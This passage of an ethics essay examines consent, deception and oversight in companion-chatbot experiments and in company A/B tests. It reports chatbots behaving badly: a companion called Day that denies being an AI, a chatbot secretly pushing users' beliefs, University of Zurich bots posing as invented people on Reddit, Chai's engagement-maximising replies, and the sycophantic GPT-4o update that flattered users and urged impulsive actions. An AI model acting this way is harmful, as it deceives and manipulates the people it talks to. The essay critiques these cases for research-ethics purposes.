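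Other studies handle minors' consent differently. In *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada*, users aged 13 to 15 only had to confirm online that a parent had agreed to an anonymous survey, and those aged 16 and 17 consented for themselves. *Repetitive negative thinking in adolescence*, an Australian study that didn't involve chatbots, required parental consent for ages 10 to 14 and had every adolescent pass a three-question test of competence.

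Ticking a box may be enough to consent to an anonymous survey, but not to a month with a chatbot that says it cares. The competence test is still worth copying, and researchers could use it to ask a 13-year-old whether the chatbot is a person and what will happen to it when the study ends.

The argument for including teenagers in some experiments is that they already use these products. In Kim and colleagues' sample, 58% of the children had used a companion app. Researchers could help them without assigning any of them to a warmer chatbot, by randomly assigning some existing users to a safeguard, such as reminders that the chatbot has no feelings, and testing whether it works. A month-long comparison of warm and cold chatbots with teenagers should wait until adult trials have shown whether the effects wear off.

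OpenAI committed $5 million to independent research on AI and teen development, including experiments, with participants aged 13 to 17 (*Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development*, 2026). Applicants had to explain their ethics review, how they would obtain consent and assent, and what they would do if a teenager disclosed harm. They needed parental consent "where appropriate".

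These are reasonable conditions, but OpenAI also requires researchers to send it a final report while only encouraging them to publish. It should have required publication, because it is hard to justify exposing a child to risk for the sake of other children if the company that sells the chatbot may be the only one to see the results.

### Changing a companion someone already loves

The experiments so far have mostly given people a chatbot they had never used. A researcher could instead recruit people who already have a chatbot companion and make it colder for a random half of them. This would be more informative, since it would test real bonds, but it would also be much harder to justify.

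Someone new to the chatbot has no bond with it to lose, and any bond they form develops under conditions the researchers set and can explain beforehand. With existing users, the experiment would deliberately damage a bond they already value. The researchers might not be able to repair it afterward, because the person would remember the weeks when their companion stopped seeming to care. Some existing users might also agree to take part mainly because they fear losing access, especially if the company that runs the chatbot is asking.

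There is good evidence that changing a chatbot hurts people who are attached to it. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) studied people in close relationships with general-purpose assistants, using 43 survey responses, 13 interviews and more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments. Participants found company changes, such as new safety restrictions or the retirement of a model, more disruptive than the opinions of their friends or the public. The Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?* mentions users who held a funeral for a retired version of Claude, and others who petitioned OpenAI to keep an older model.

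Researchers can study the loss of a chatbot companion without causing it, because companies cause such losses regularly. Lee and colleagues tracked the mood and topics of a Reddit community before and after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. Without random assignment, they can't rule out that something else changed at the same time, but their research didn't cause anyone to lose a companion.

Deng and colleagues instead recruited people who already used companion chatbots but gave them new characters on a separate platform, leaving their original relationships alone.

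### The dispute over regulating love

Some people who use companion chatbots object to research even when nobody alters their chatbot. OpenAI is funding psychologist Sandra Langeslag and information systems researcher Necdet Gürkan to study romantic love for AI, according to the University of Missouri–St. Louis announcement *Faculty members Sandra Langeslag and Necdet Gürkan team up for interdisciplinary research* (2026). The university lists the award as $99,921, from spring 2026 to spring 2028.

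Researchers plan to survey people who are in love with an AI companion, asking among other things whether they want to be more or less in love. In a laboratory study, they will measure participants' brain activity while showing them pictures of their AI companion, their human partner if they have one, a friend and a stranger. They will also test "love regulation", which means deliberately trying to increase or decrease one's feelings.

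*Regulating Attachment*, an essay by someone who calls three AI companions "daughters", urges people with companions not to take part. The essayist thinks the real aim is to control attachment, and also criticizes the questionnaire. It lists "pregnant" as a marital status, for example, without making clear whether this means in real life or in role-play. It also has questions about guilt and worthlessness, but none about whether these feelings come from the relationship, from other people's contempt or from something unrelated. That omission is a serious flaw if the researchers want to know how the relationship affects people.

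The essayist wouldn't mind if OpenAI made future models less likely to inspire romance, but thinks pushing existing partners into the "friend zone" would clearly do harm. This is much like the distinction between a new companion and an established one.

*Love Regulation Is Conversion Therapy* goes further and compares the research to attempts to change people's sexual orientation. The comparison seems unfair to this study, because Langeslag and Gürkan are testing ways to strengthen love as well as weaken it, and their participants volunteer. It would be more apt if a company later used the techniques on people who hadn't asked to change.

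The essay's complaint about the funder is stronger. OpenAI makes the chatbot, chose which researchers to fund and will receive the results. Gürkan presents this as an advantage, since OpenAI "will actually develop or fine-tune their AI tools" in response. But OpenAI's interests may differ from its users' interests, because users' attachment can bring the company loyal customers as well as lawsuits.

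The grant came from a program of up to $2 million that OpenAI described in *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) as supporting independent research to inform its own safety work. In a commentary published by UC Riverside (2025), researchers in developmental psychology and AI called the funding a fig leaf and criticized the size of the grants, which the company capped at $100,000 each. The John Templeton Foundation, which like other foundations has an agenda but doesn't sell the chatbot, is giving $3.5 million to a single three-year study of AI agents and wellbeing, according to Purdue University.

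### Asking companion users first

Lee and colleagues avoided some of this hostility by consulting three moderators of companion communities on Reddit and Discord, who reviewed and approved the survey questions before data collection began. Some questions about how humanlike people found their companions raised concerns because they seemed to imply that AI is conscious, so the researchers removed them from the versions of the survey they shared in two Reddit communities. They also stopped calling participants "users", a word the communities felt diminished their relationships.

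This kind of review would probably have caught the problem with "pregnant". It also gives researchers some warning about which parts of a study will upset people. An ethics board with no companion users may not foresee this.

Consultation has drawbacks, though. Lee and colleagues lost answers to the questions they cut, and moderators of a community for people who love their chatbots are unlikely to speak for those who left because the relationship was hurting them. Researchers should therefore also consult former users and let both groups comment on the whole design, without letting either veto questions about harm.

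## What must participants be told, and when may it wait?

Telling people that a study will test whether a chatbot makes them attached may change their answers. Some will report more attachment than they feel because they want to be helpful, and others will report less because they don't want to seem like the kind of person who falls for a chatbot. But people who don't know that the study is about attachment can't weigh its main risk before they join.

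Researchers would also find it hard to hide an interest in attachment in this kind of trial. Kirk and colleagues asked participants before the first conversation how likely they were to seek AI companionship, and asked about separation distress every Friday. Most people could probably guess this interest after a Friday or two. Hiding it at the start would do little to protect later data, and would leave people uninformed when they were deciding whether to join.

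### What researchers can leave out

Researchers might keep four facts from participants: that their partner is an AI, that the researchers are varying its behavior, which version each participant has been given, and that the outcome being measured is attachment.

Telling participants that their partner is an AI can change how close they feel to it. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz et al., 2026) reports two randomized studies in which 492 people got to know a partner online by text. In emotionally engaging conversations, participants felt closer to the AI than to human partners, but only when the researchers had labeled the AI as human. This might justify hiding the AI in a study of bots that pass for people. But people who use companion chatbots know they are talking to an AI, so a trial that hid this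 would deceive its participants and fail to reproduce the kind of relationship it was meant to study.

Researchers don't need to hide that they are varying the chatbot's behavior either. They can explain that some versions are friendlier than others without telling anyone which one they have. Saying nothing can easily turn into deception. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers instructed a chatbot to act as an ethics coach with a "neutral position" while nudging people's ratings of an immoral event. It tried to raise ratings below 5 on a nine-point scale and lower those above 5. Anyone who thought the coach was neutral was wrong about the most important fact, which was that it was trying to change their rating.

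Researchers can safely wait until the end of the study to tell participants which version of the chatbot they had. Someone who knew they had the warmest of five chatbots might start watching themselves for signs of attachment. Patients in drug trials similarly agree beforehand not to know whether they are getting the drug or a placebo.

It is harder to decide whether researchers may hide that they are measuring attachment. Telling participants threatens the results less than researchers might fear, because they can tell every group the same thing. If knowing this makes everyone report five points less sadness, the difference between the warm and cold chatbot groups stays the same. The comparison suffers only if the disclosure affects the groups differently. For example, people who notice that their chatbot is friendly may guess that the researchers expect them to become attached, and answer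 accordingly. That could well happen, but researchers can measure it in a short, low-risk pilot by giving a random half of the participants a fuller explanation.

Even if the consent form is completely honest, the chatbot may deceive participants. The relationship-seeking behavior in the British trial included simulated emotion and claims of lived experience. A chatbot that describes its weekend is saying something false because researchers set it up to do so. Participants should know beforehand that this may happen.

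### What the rules allow

In research ethics, deception means leading participants to believe something false, while incomplete disclosure means withholding part of a study's purpose or design without telling them anything false. The Belmont Report accepts incomplete disclosure only if the research truly needs it, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and the researchers have an adequate plan for debriefing (telling participants afterward what they did and why). It also requires researchers never to hide risks to get people to cooperate, and to answer direct questions truthfully.

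Under the Common Rule, an ethics board can waive consent or let researchers omit parts of it, but only if the study meets five conditions. Researchers running a four-week trial would have difficulty meeting several of them if they hid from participants that they were interested in attachment.

| Condition for waiving or altering consent | Would the trial meet it? |
|---|---|
| The research involves no more than minimal risk | Disputed, and doubtful if a warm chatbot discusses people's emotions |
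| Researchers could not practicably do the study otherwise | Doubtful, since they can tell every group the same thing |
| If they use identifiable records, they could not practicably use anonymous ones | Probably, if they remove names or can show why they need them |
| The change does not harm participants' rights or welfare | Doubtful, since some people would refuse if they knew |
| Participants get the missing information later, where appropriate | Yes, with a good debriefing |

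If a review board thinks a month with a warm chatbot exceeds minimal risk, it can't let researchers leave out any required part of consent, however useful secrecy would be. Researchers may reply that four weeks of short chats are safe even though years of heavy use are dangerous. That position is coherent, but they would need evidence that the short chats are safe.

The regulation also requires a board that lets researchers leave out particular details to make sure that people still get the information a reasonable person would want before deciding. A reasonable person would surely want to know that the study may make them sad to lose a chatbot. Strangely, a board can set this requirement aside if it waives consent altogether, even though a full waiver has to meet the same five conditions as leaving out details.

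The ethics code of the American Psychological Association (APA) binds the association's members, so it doesn't automatically cover the computer scientists who run many chatbot studies. Four of its standards are relevant here.

Standard 8.05 lets psychologists skip consent where law or regulations permit it, or for a few kinds of research, such as anonymous questionnaires, that they wouldn't expect to cause distress or harm. A month of assigned conversation isn't one of those kinds, so a psychologist could skip consent for it only under a rule like the Common Rule. Clicking "Agree" on an app's terms of service would not be enough. Under Standard 8.06, psychologists should avoid excessive inducements, financial or otherwise, that are likely to coerce people into taking part.

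Standard 8.07 allows deception only if the study has significant value and no effective honest alternative is feasible. It forbids deceiving people about research that psychologists can reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. The average effects in the British trial were far from severe, so this ban wouldn't rule out deception in most similar trials. The honest-alternative requirement is a bigger obstacle, because researchers can study warmth and attachment while telling people so. Standard 8.08 covers debriefing.

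### Agreeing in advance to be misled

In 2004, David Wendler and Franklin Miller proposed a middle course between full disclosure and secrecy, which ethicists call authorized deception. Researchers would tell people before a study that they will be misled or kept partly uninformed, and let them decide whether to join on those terms. Under the Common Rule, an experiment that relies on the exemption for benign behavioral interventions can now mislead participants about its nature or purpose only if they have agreed to this in advance.

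*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) describes a large experiment in which participants asked a chatbot for practical advice, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after. In some groups, the researchers had given the chatbot a hidden incentive to push people toward a particular view. Participants knew from the consent form that they would be talking to an AI and that the researchers were withholding some details. At the end, the researchers revealed the hidden incentive and explained that they were studying covert influence. They kept to fairly ordinary topics and avoided extreme dangers such as self-harm.

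People who expect to be deceived may behave unnaturally. Martin and Katz tested a similar concern in 2010 with placebo pain relief, which depends on people believing in the treatment. They found that including authorized deception in the consent process did not change the size of the placebo effect. This is encouraging, although suspicious participants have far more time to look for the deception during a month of conversation than during a short pain experiment.

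A more serious problem is that a general warning gives people little information for deciding whether to take part. Someone who agrees to be misled in a chat about investing hasn't agreed to be misled about the risk of being miserable by the end of the month. Researchers should state what kind of fact they are withholding and promise that they aren't hiding any known risk. A team that can't truthfully make that promise shouldn't use authorized deception.

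### Two experiments from Zurich

Researchers at two universities in Zurich took very different approaches to disclosure. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) describes a study, led from ETH Zürich, in which 22 adults chatted with an AI companion called Day for about a month. The researchers explained in the consent form that Day was an AI that mimics human behavior and that other people might analyze the conversations.

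The researchers did not tell participants that the chatbot, Day, followed one of two strategies. It either pursued a topic in depth, even when the participant tried to change the subject, or switched topics readily and acted bored. The researchers changed the strategy on fixed dates, so Day's behavior shifted suddenly for 18 of the 22 participants.

They revealed all this in a 40-minute interview. Participants first went through their own conversations and pointed out anything that struck them. They then read anonymous excerpts from other people's chats, and several began to suspect that what had felt personal was part of a pattern. Finally, the researchers showed each participant what had guided Day: a psychological profile of them, a list of memories, advice on how to talk to them, and goals for future conversations. Participants could ask questions and withdraw their data.

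All 22 participants saw their past conversations differently after the reveal, but they disagreed about whether they had wanted to know. One called Day "the mastermind of our conversation." Another compared the information to knowing how a vacuum cleaner works, which nobody needs to know to use one. A third liked the design but would have preferred not to know about it during the month, because he would have kept looking for the hooks. His reaction is a good argument for waiting to tell participants some details.

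Yun and colleagues undermined their honest consent form by instructing Day to present itself as human. When one participant asked how an AI could eat pizza, Day denied being an AI and asked whether a lazy day had messed with her head. She probably wasn't fooled, since her question assumed Day was an AI. But if researchers must answer direct questions truthfully, they shouldn't build a chatbot that answers them falsely. The pretense also backfired, since five participants objected when Day described doing physical things such as making coffee.

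The experiment at the University of Zurich was far worse. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part. Some accounts posed as invented people, including a rape survivor, a trauma counselor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, another AI model first guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. In that model's instructions, the researchers falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

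An ethics committee reviewed the plan in 2024. According to the university, the committee called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice wasn't binding, and the researchers went ahead without telling users, which broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments.

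The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after collecting their data. The moderators announced it publicly in April and complained to the university. They objected to the lack of consent and the invented identities, and wrote that the researchers had switched from arguments based on values to personalized ones without going back to the ethics committee. They asked the university to oppose publication and to apologize.

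The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and its committee promised to review studies more strictly and involve online communities beforehand. It initially declined to stop publication because it considered the findings important and the risks minimal. After a public outcry, the researchers decided not to publish.

The researchers' best defense was that telling forum members about the experiment would have made it unrealistic, because anyone using AI to manipulate a forum would not announce it. That is true, and a better reason for secrecy than companion chatbot researchers have. But the moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness using existing posts from the same forum, without experimenting on its members. The researchers could also have built a simulated forum and recruited volunteers who agreed in advance to some deception. The test would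 have been somewhat less realistic, but it would have kept people from confiding in an invented rape survivor.

The two cases also show that what an ethics committee can enforce matters more than whether it approves a study. The University of Zurich's committee identified the main problems a year before the public did, but it couldn't make anyone fix them.

### Can consent decay?

People who agree to a month-long trial can leave on any day, and researchers usually take their staying as a sign that they still consent. In a trial of attachment, this assumption is open to an unusual objection. The argument runs as follows:

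1. Consent to a long trial has to continue, and the main evidence that it does is that people are willing to stay.
2. A chatbot that invites a bond makes people want to continue.
3. It does this without giving them better reasons to continue.
4. So people's willingness to stay is partly a product of the treatment, and becomes weaker evidence of free consent as the trial goes on.

The evidence for the second premise is suggestive but indirect, because wanting an AI companion in the future isn't the same as wanting to stay in a study. In the British trial, warm chatbots increased both separation distress and interest in future AI companionship. People who felt more distress were also much more interested in future companionship, and this link was stronger with warmer chatbots.

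The still unpublished weekly conversations about people's willingness to continue should provide more direct evidence. Kirk and colleagues list them among the tasks on the chatbot's influence, but their main text does not explain what they instructed the chatbot to do. If the chatbot discussed the question neutrally, the task tests whether a warm manner is enough to affect people's willingness to stay. If it tried to persuade them, the researchers were using the treatment to argue against leaving, even though participants had a right to leave at any time. Researchers could study such persuasion more safely by having the chatbot discuss an imaginary extra week and asking about the real trial separately.

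Dropout was similar at every level of warmth, which is some evidence against the second premise. If warm chatbots made people unwilling to leave, fewer people should have dropped out of the warm groups. However, the researchers paid bonuses for completing each week, and dropout was so low overall that an effect of warmth would be hard to detect.

The third premise is more debatable. Warm chatbots did not improve wellbeing, so people's desire for more does not seem to have come from discovering a lasting benefit. But most participants enjoyed the study, and enjoying someone's company is usually a good enough reason to keep seeing them.

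One objection to this argument is that many treatments change what people want. Someone in a trial of piano lessons may come to love the piano, and a patient whose depression lifts may become more willing to keep taking the drug. Nobody concludes that these people have stopped consenting, and if every change in preferences undermined consent, hardly any long trial would be ethical.

This reply succeeds against the strong claim that consent expires, but it is less convincing against the weaker claim that willingness to stay becomes poorer evidence that all is well. In a trial of an addictive painkiller, a sensible doctor wouldn't take a patient's growing wish for the drug as proof of that. For most people, a month of short chats is probably much closer to piano lessons than to opioids, but researchers can't assume this about everyone, and the exceptions will be the least likely to ask to leave.

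Researchers shouldn't remove people just for wanting to stay, since that would override an adult's choice based on a theory. They should instead look for better evidence of what people want. The quality of that evidence depends mainly on when people are asked and who asks them.

Asking for consent again each week is easy, but researchers learn very little if people click "yes" out of habit. The timing of the question can also bias the answer. Chatting with a warm chatbot briefly improves people's mood, so researchers should ask before the day's chat rather than right after it. They should also make clear that participants who leave will still get that week's bonus.

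Repeated consent has a clearer benefit for privacy. In the first week of the British trial, people who discussed their emotions were about 4 points more comfortable sharing personal thoughts than those who debated policy, and by the fourth week the gap was about 9 points. People who agreed on the first day to let researchers read their conversations may not have foreseen what they would later reveal. A weekly reminder, with an easy way to delete a conversation, would help.

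Cooling-off days are harder to judge. A few days without the chatbot would let the effect of the last conversation wear off, and might remind people how they spend their time without it. But someone who has become attached may miss the chatbot most during the break and be more eager to return. The British participants had every weekend off, and their separation distress still rose over the month. A break is therefore useful mainly because researchers can ask how the person felt without the chatbot. They shouldn't treat a return after two days as proof of a free choice.

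The most valuable safeguard is probably to hold the consent check outside the chat. A member of the research team, or better still someone who doesn't depend on the study's success, could phone or write to participants. Before the chatbot has had any influence, this person could ask each participant what changes would make them want to stop, such as sleeping badly or canceling plans with friends. Halfway through, they could remind each participant of their answer. This respects participants' judgment without relying only on judgment that the trial may have altered.

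Checking transcripts for signs of pressure would not be a good substitute, because a conversation can look harmless and still influence someone a great deal. *The Hidden Puppet Master* compared several automated measures of manipulation with how far people's beliefs moved. Only one measure correlated significantly with the size of the change, and the correlation was weak (0.14).

### Telling people afterward

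Under the APA code, psychologists must explain any deception as early as feasible, preferably when a person's participation ends and at the latest when data collection ends. They must also let participants withdraw their data. More generally, they must promptly offer participants information about the study, take reasonable steps to correct misconceptions, and try to limit any harm they discover.

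Kirk and colleagues debriefed participants more fully than many teams do. They explained the aims of the research, the range of opinion about AI consciousness, and theories of why people respond socially to machines.

It's less clear how well debriefing works. In one study, warm chatbots made people somewhat more likely to believe that AI is conscious, but the paper's main text reports no check on whether the debriefing changed this. *The Hidden Puppet Master* didn't measure whether participants' new beliefs lasted, so it can't show whether revealing the chatbot's incentive undid its influence. Researchers could find out by repeating a few questions a week after the debriefing.

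Debriefing can also hurt people. A participant having a bad month might have looked forward to talking to a chatbot that seemed to care. If they then learn that they were randomly assigned to the warm condition, and that the researchers wanted to see how sad they would be when it ended, this could spoil a comforting memory and make them feel foolish for having cared.

Ethicists use the term "inflicted insight" for painful self-knowledge that people gain from an experiment without asking for it. The classic example is Stanley Milgram's obedience research, in which people learned that they would obey orders to give a stranger what they believed were severe electric shocks. Many were distressed, although 84% of those who answered a later survey were glad to have taken part.

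The reveal in the study by Yun and colleagues carried a similar risk. One profile attributed "deep-seated guilt" and anxiety to the participant, and the accompanying notes traced the guilt to childhood. People who signed up to chat with an AI may not want to read that about themselves, especially since the AI could be wrong. A researcher was there to talk it over, but a team that shows such a profile on a web page at the end of a survey won't know how participants react.

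The APA code allows psychologists to delay or withhold information for humane reasons if they take steps to reduce the risk of harm. But withholding it would leave participants with a false picture of what happened, just when some of them have become more interested in finding another AI companion. They may find out anyway, from the published paper or from other participants online.

It is better to tell participants more at the start, so that researchers have less to reveal afterward. Someone who knew from the first day that researchers had set the chatbot's warmth and were studying attachment only needs to learn which version they had. Researchers can ask how much detail the person wants, and can truthfully add that people commonly become fond of a friendly chatbot. People who had a cold chatbot need a debriefing too, because some may have wondered what they did to make it so distant and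 would be relieved to hear that researchers had set it that way before the first conversation.

If participants can withdraw their data, those who feel most hurt may be the most likely to do so, which would make the trial look safer than it was. Researchers should still honor these requests and publish how many people in each group withdrew their data.

### A model consent passage

The passage below is for a four-week trial in which each adult talks to either a warmer or a colder chatbot. Participants would read it alongside the usual information about contacts, privacy law and ethics approval. The researchers would withhold only which version each participant has.

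> We want to find out whether a chatbot's friendliness affects how attached people become to it and how they feel when they stop using it. You will talk to a chatbot for about ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. It is an AI, and no person writes its replies. A computer will choose at random whether you get a warmer or a colder version. We will not tell you which one you have until the end, because knowing might change your answers. The chatbot may claim to have feelings, memories or a life of its own. We have set some versions to talk this way, and we ask you not to rely on these claims. You may enjoy the conversations, but you may also come to miss the chatbot, feel sad when the study ends, or want to use similar products afterward. In an earlier four-week trial, people with warmer chatbots felt somewhat sadder when each week's conversations ended than people with colder ones, but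 on average their mental health was no better or worse. We do not know how long these effects last, or whether some people react much more strongly. We are not hiding any risk that we know about. You will lose access to the chatbot after four weeks, and we will remind you a week before. You can skip a day or leave at any time, and we will still pay you for that week in full. Because the chatbot may make you want to stay, a person who does not work on the study will phone you after the second week and ask whether you want to continue. Before you start, we will ask what would make you want to stop, and that person will remind you of your answer. When the study ends, we will tell you which version you had and answer your questions, and you can then ask us to delete your conversations and answers.

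Before participants sign the consent form, researchers should ask them whether a person writes the chatbot's replies, what the study measures, and what happens to the chatbot after four weeks. Anyone who gets an answer wrong should discuss it with a researcher before starting.

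## Who reviews the experiments companies run on their own users?

A company that wants to compare a warmer chatbot with a colder one can quickly change which version its existing users get. In most cases, no law requires it to get their consent first or submit its plan to an ethics board.

### Why the Common Rule misses most company tests

Companies pay for their own product tests, which is enough to keep most of these tests outside the Common Rule. An app that claims to treat depression might come under the Food and Drug Administration's rules for trials of medical devices, but an app that offers only companionship can fall outside them.

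Even a federally funded test would need review only if it counted as research, which depends on the test's purpose. Suppose a university and a company each give 1,000 people a warm chatbot and another 1,000 a cold one for a month. The university is doing research because it wants to learn how warmth affects attachment in general. The company can call its test product improvement because it wants to know which version to sell, even though its users run the same risk as the university's participants.

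University researchers can join a company's experiment without sending it through full review. Under the Common Rule, a study has human subjects only if the researchers intervene or interact with people, or obtain private information that identifies them. A professor who receives a file with the names removed after the company has finished does neither. Under federal guidance, academics can also help write the paper without their university counting as engaged in the research. Cornell's ethics board used similar reasoning about the Facebook study.

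Lighter review makes sense for existing records, but not for new experiments. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026), a company study of past customer conversations, makes this distinction. No ethics board reviewed the study, which the paper says might qualify for the exemption for existing records. But the paper acknowledges that accepting blanket terms of service is not informed consent, and that some of the customers were elderly parents making financial decisions under emotional pressure. It recommends formal review before anyone runs an A/B test on such people. Lighter review becomes a problem when the existing records come from an experiment that nobody reviewed.

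Companies still run randomized experiments on this basis. In *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a field test of sales chatbots, the website owners gave written consent to randomization, but the visitors who talked to the chatbots were given only a privacy notice and a consent banner. The paper does not report any outside ethics approval. The experiment did include some precautions. Both chatbots told visitors that they were AI, and auditors who didn't know which version they were reading checked thousands of conversations, plus every one that drew a complaint. Companies can take such precautions without a law requiring them, but they can also skip them.

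### Chai

Chai runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company made those chatbots more engaging. The language model Chai used is long obsolete, but the method is simple and any company could repeat it.

For each message, the chatbot wrote four possible replies. A second, smaller model predicted which reply would keep the user talking, and the app sent that one. The researchers trained the second model on millions of examples from past conversations, so they didn't need to ask anyone for ratings. In the most successful version, a reply counted as good if the user kept writing and didn't press the button for a different reply.

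To see whether this brought people back, Chai split new users into groups of at least 10,000 and followed them for 30 days. The share of people still using the app on day 30 was 30.3% higher with the best version than with the ordinary chatbot. This increase is relative, so if 100 out of every 1,000 new users stayed with the ordinary chatbot, about 130 would stay with the best version. In other tests, the average conversation grew by up to 70%.

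Conversation length and user retention were only partly related. A model that only predicted whether the user would continue made conversations 23.6% longer and raised retention by 12.1%. One that only predicted whether the user would accept the reply made conversations 3.6% longer but raised retention by 24.7%. So a company can get users to come back without drawing out every chat, which is relevant to any attempt to regulate that practice.

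The paper's main text mentions neither consent nor ethics review, although two of the authors were at the University of Cambridge. It reports no measure of loneliness, sleep or dependence. A test that measures only use can't show whether people talked longer because the chatbot had become better company or because they had formed a harmful habit. Chai also published the anonymized conversations for other researchers to use, but anonymization is weak protection for people who may have identified themselves in what they wrote.

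*Blending Is All You Need*, a 2024 follow-up, reports more A/B tests on Chai's users. It concedes that retention may not match what its authors care about, and uses the average time each visitor spends on the app instead.

### Koko

Koko is a nonprofit whose users give each other emotional support. In January 2023, its co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that Koko had supported about 4,000 people using GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. According to the thread, which Upcarta reproduces, the model had helped with about 30,000 messages. Morris told Gizmodo that volunteers could ask the model for a draft and then edit, send or reject it.

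Recipients rated these messages higher than messages people had written alone, and response times halved. Koko soon withdrew the feature. Morris wrote that it stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped, because "simulated empathy feels weird, empty." He told Gizmodo Australia that Koko had explained the feature when people signed up and had labeled the messages as written with "Koko Bot". But if people were put off once they learned of the machine's help, some of them had probably missed the explanation and the label.

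Morris said the project was exempt from informed consent because Koko had used no personal information and didn't plan to publish a study, according to a Motherboard report in the AI Incident Database. Canadian Healthcare Technology reports that he also said everyone agrees to use the service.

These are poor reasons. "Exempt" is a category for studies that the Common Rule covers. If Koko used no federal money, the rule probably didn't apply, and the study needed no exemption. A plan not to publish is relevant to whether a project counts as research, but it doesn't make the project exempt, and Morris had already announced the results on Twitter. Agreeing to use a support service also doesn't amount to consenting to an experiment. Motherboard inferred that no ethics board had reviewed the project. After the criticism, Morris wrote that Koko's clinical advisory board would discuss guidelines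 for future experiments, including ethics board approval, according to Trammell's *Critics Flag Mental Health Site's AI Chatbot Experiment*.

An earlier Koko experiment involved people at much greater risk. In August and September 2022, Morris and several academic psychologists studied people aged 18 to 25 who had posted words suggesting a crisis on platforms such as Discord and Telegram. Malwarebytes' *"Just awful" experiment points suicidal teens at chatbot* (2023) reports that each person was randomly given either the usual referral to a crisis line or a one-minute exercise meant to work better. The participants didn't know they were in a study.

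The team ran the experiment as "nonhuman subjects research", according to a Motherboard report excerpted on downes.ca. Under that label, the Common Rule's consent requirement doesn't apply. Press accounts don't make clear what an ethics board examined before the team adopted that label, so there is no public sign that anyone independent weighed the risk to the people in crisis. Morris defended the design by arguing that social media companies do too little for people at risk, and that these people might not have taken part if asked for consent.

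His second point has some merit. A suicidal person shouldn't have to get through a consent form to reach help, and neither group received less than Koko's usual response. This is close to the kind of test that Meyer defends, in which both options would be acceptable without an experiment. But the Common Rule already lets a board waive consent when a study meets certain conditions. A board could have considered whether Koko's study met them, and what the team would do if someone got worse.

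### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28.

Before launching the update, OpenAI ran automated evaluations and an A/B test on a small number of users, looking at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The users seemed to like the new model. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. It launched the update because the test results were good, and later said this was "the wrong call."

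The test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it used the same sort of user rating that OpenAI had added to the model's training. OpenAI thinks that adding these thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped weaken the main training signal that had limited sycophancy. If people reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will learn to flatter, and it will also do well in an A/B test based on their ratings. In a passage quoted on OpenAI's community forum, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

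OpenAI could have used better measures. A month earlier, it had published a trial with MIT that measured loneliness and emotional dependence. But the company was not yet using its work on emotional reliance to decide on launches.

Before the A/B test, an ethics board might have asked two very useful questions: which harms OpenAI would look for, and what result would stop the launch. But a board that reviews experiments would have had authority only over the small test, and most of the harm came from the launch. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million.

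The company promised to let problems of personality and behavior block a launch even when A/B tests look good, to add tests for sycophancy, and to give more weight to expert testers. It also said it might add an "alpha" phase for users who choose to try a model early. This would introduce some consent, because volunteers would know that a new model was being tested. A company could then randomly assign half of them to the old model. Volunteers would probably be more enthusiastic than most users, so the results might not hold for everyone.

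### What the laws reach

No American law directly addresses A/B tests of a chatbot's warmth. The closest bill, the DETOUR Act (2023), died in Congress. In 2014, its Democratic sponsor, Senator Mark Warner, had asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate the Facebook experiment, according to the Augusta Free Press.

The bill would have required companies with more than 100 million users in a 30-day period to get each user's express consent before sorting people into groups for behavioral research "designed by the experimenter or researcher to alter or manipulate the emotions of users." Agreeing to general terms of service would not have counted as consent. Users under 17 could not have consented, so such experiments on them would have been illegal. Every 90 days, the company would have had to tell affected users the general purpose of the research. It would also have needed a review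 board with the power to change or refuse a study, and would have had to give the FTC the members' names, pay and conflicts of interest.

The word "designed" leaves a large gap in this proposal. Chai designed its tests to make conversations longer and bring people back, so any effect on their emotions was officially a side effect. OpenAI could have argued that it designed its update to make ChatGPT more helpful. The threshold of 100 million users would also have exempted Koko, Chai (which had millions of users), and small companion apps.

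An earlier draft, the 2021 U.S. Senate text, was broader and called for a review board for any behavioral or psychological experiment "of any purpose". The board's independence was doubtful in the later version, since the company would have appointed it and Senator Warner's office (2023) itself described it as internal. The FTC would have had two years to write rules protecting the board from the company's influence. The American Action Forum objected that the bill would massively extend the FTC's authority, including over how companies group their users.

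Maryland has gone further than Congress with a 2002 law, which Grimmelmann invoked against Facebook. It requires anyone conducting research on human subjects in the state to follow the federal regulations, whoever funds the research. But the state uses the federal definition of research. Chai's published study might well have counted if the company had tested people in Maryland, but a test that a company runs only to choose a product, and never publishes, might not. The law thus gives companies one more reason not to share their results. It is also unclear how the law applies to a company in California with a few thousand users in Maryland, and no court seems to have settled the question.

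The FTC can demand information even where it has no rule to enforce. In September 2025, the FTC (2025) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to report how they test for and monitor harm from companion chatbots, particularly to children. The orders are for a study with no specific law enforcement purpose.

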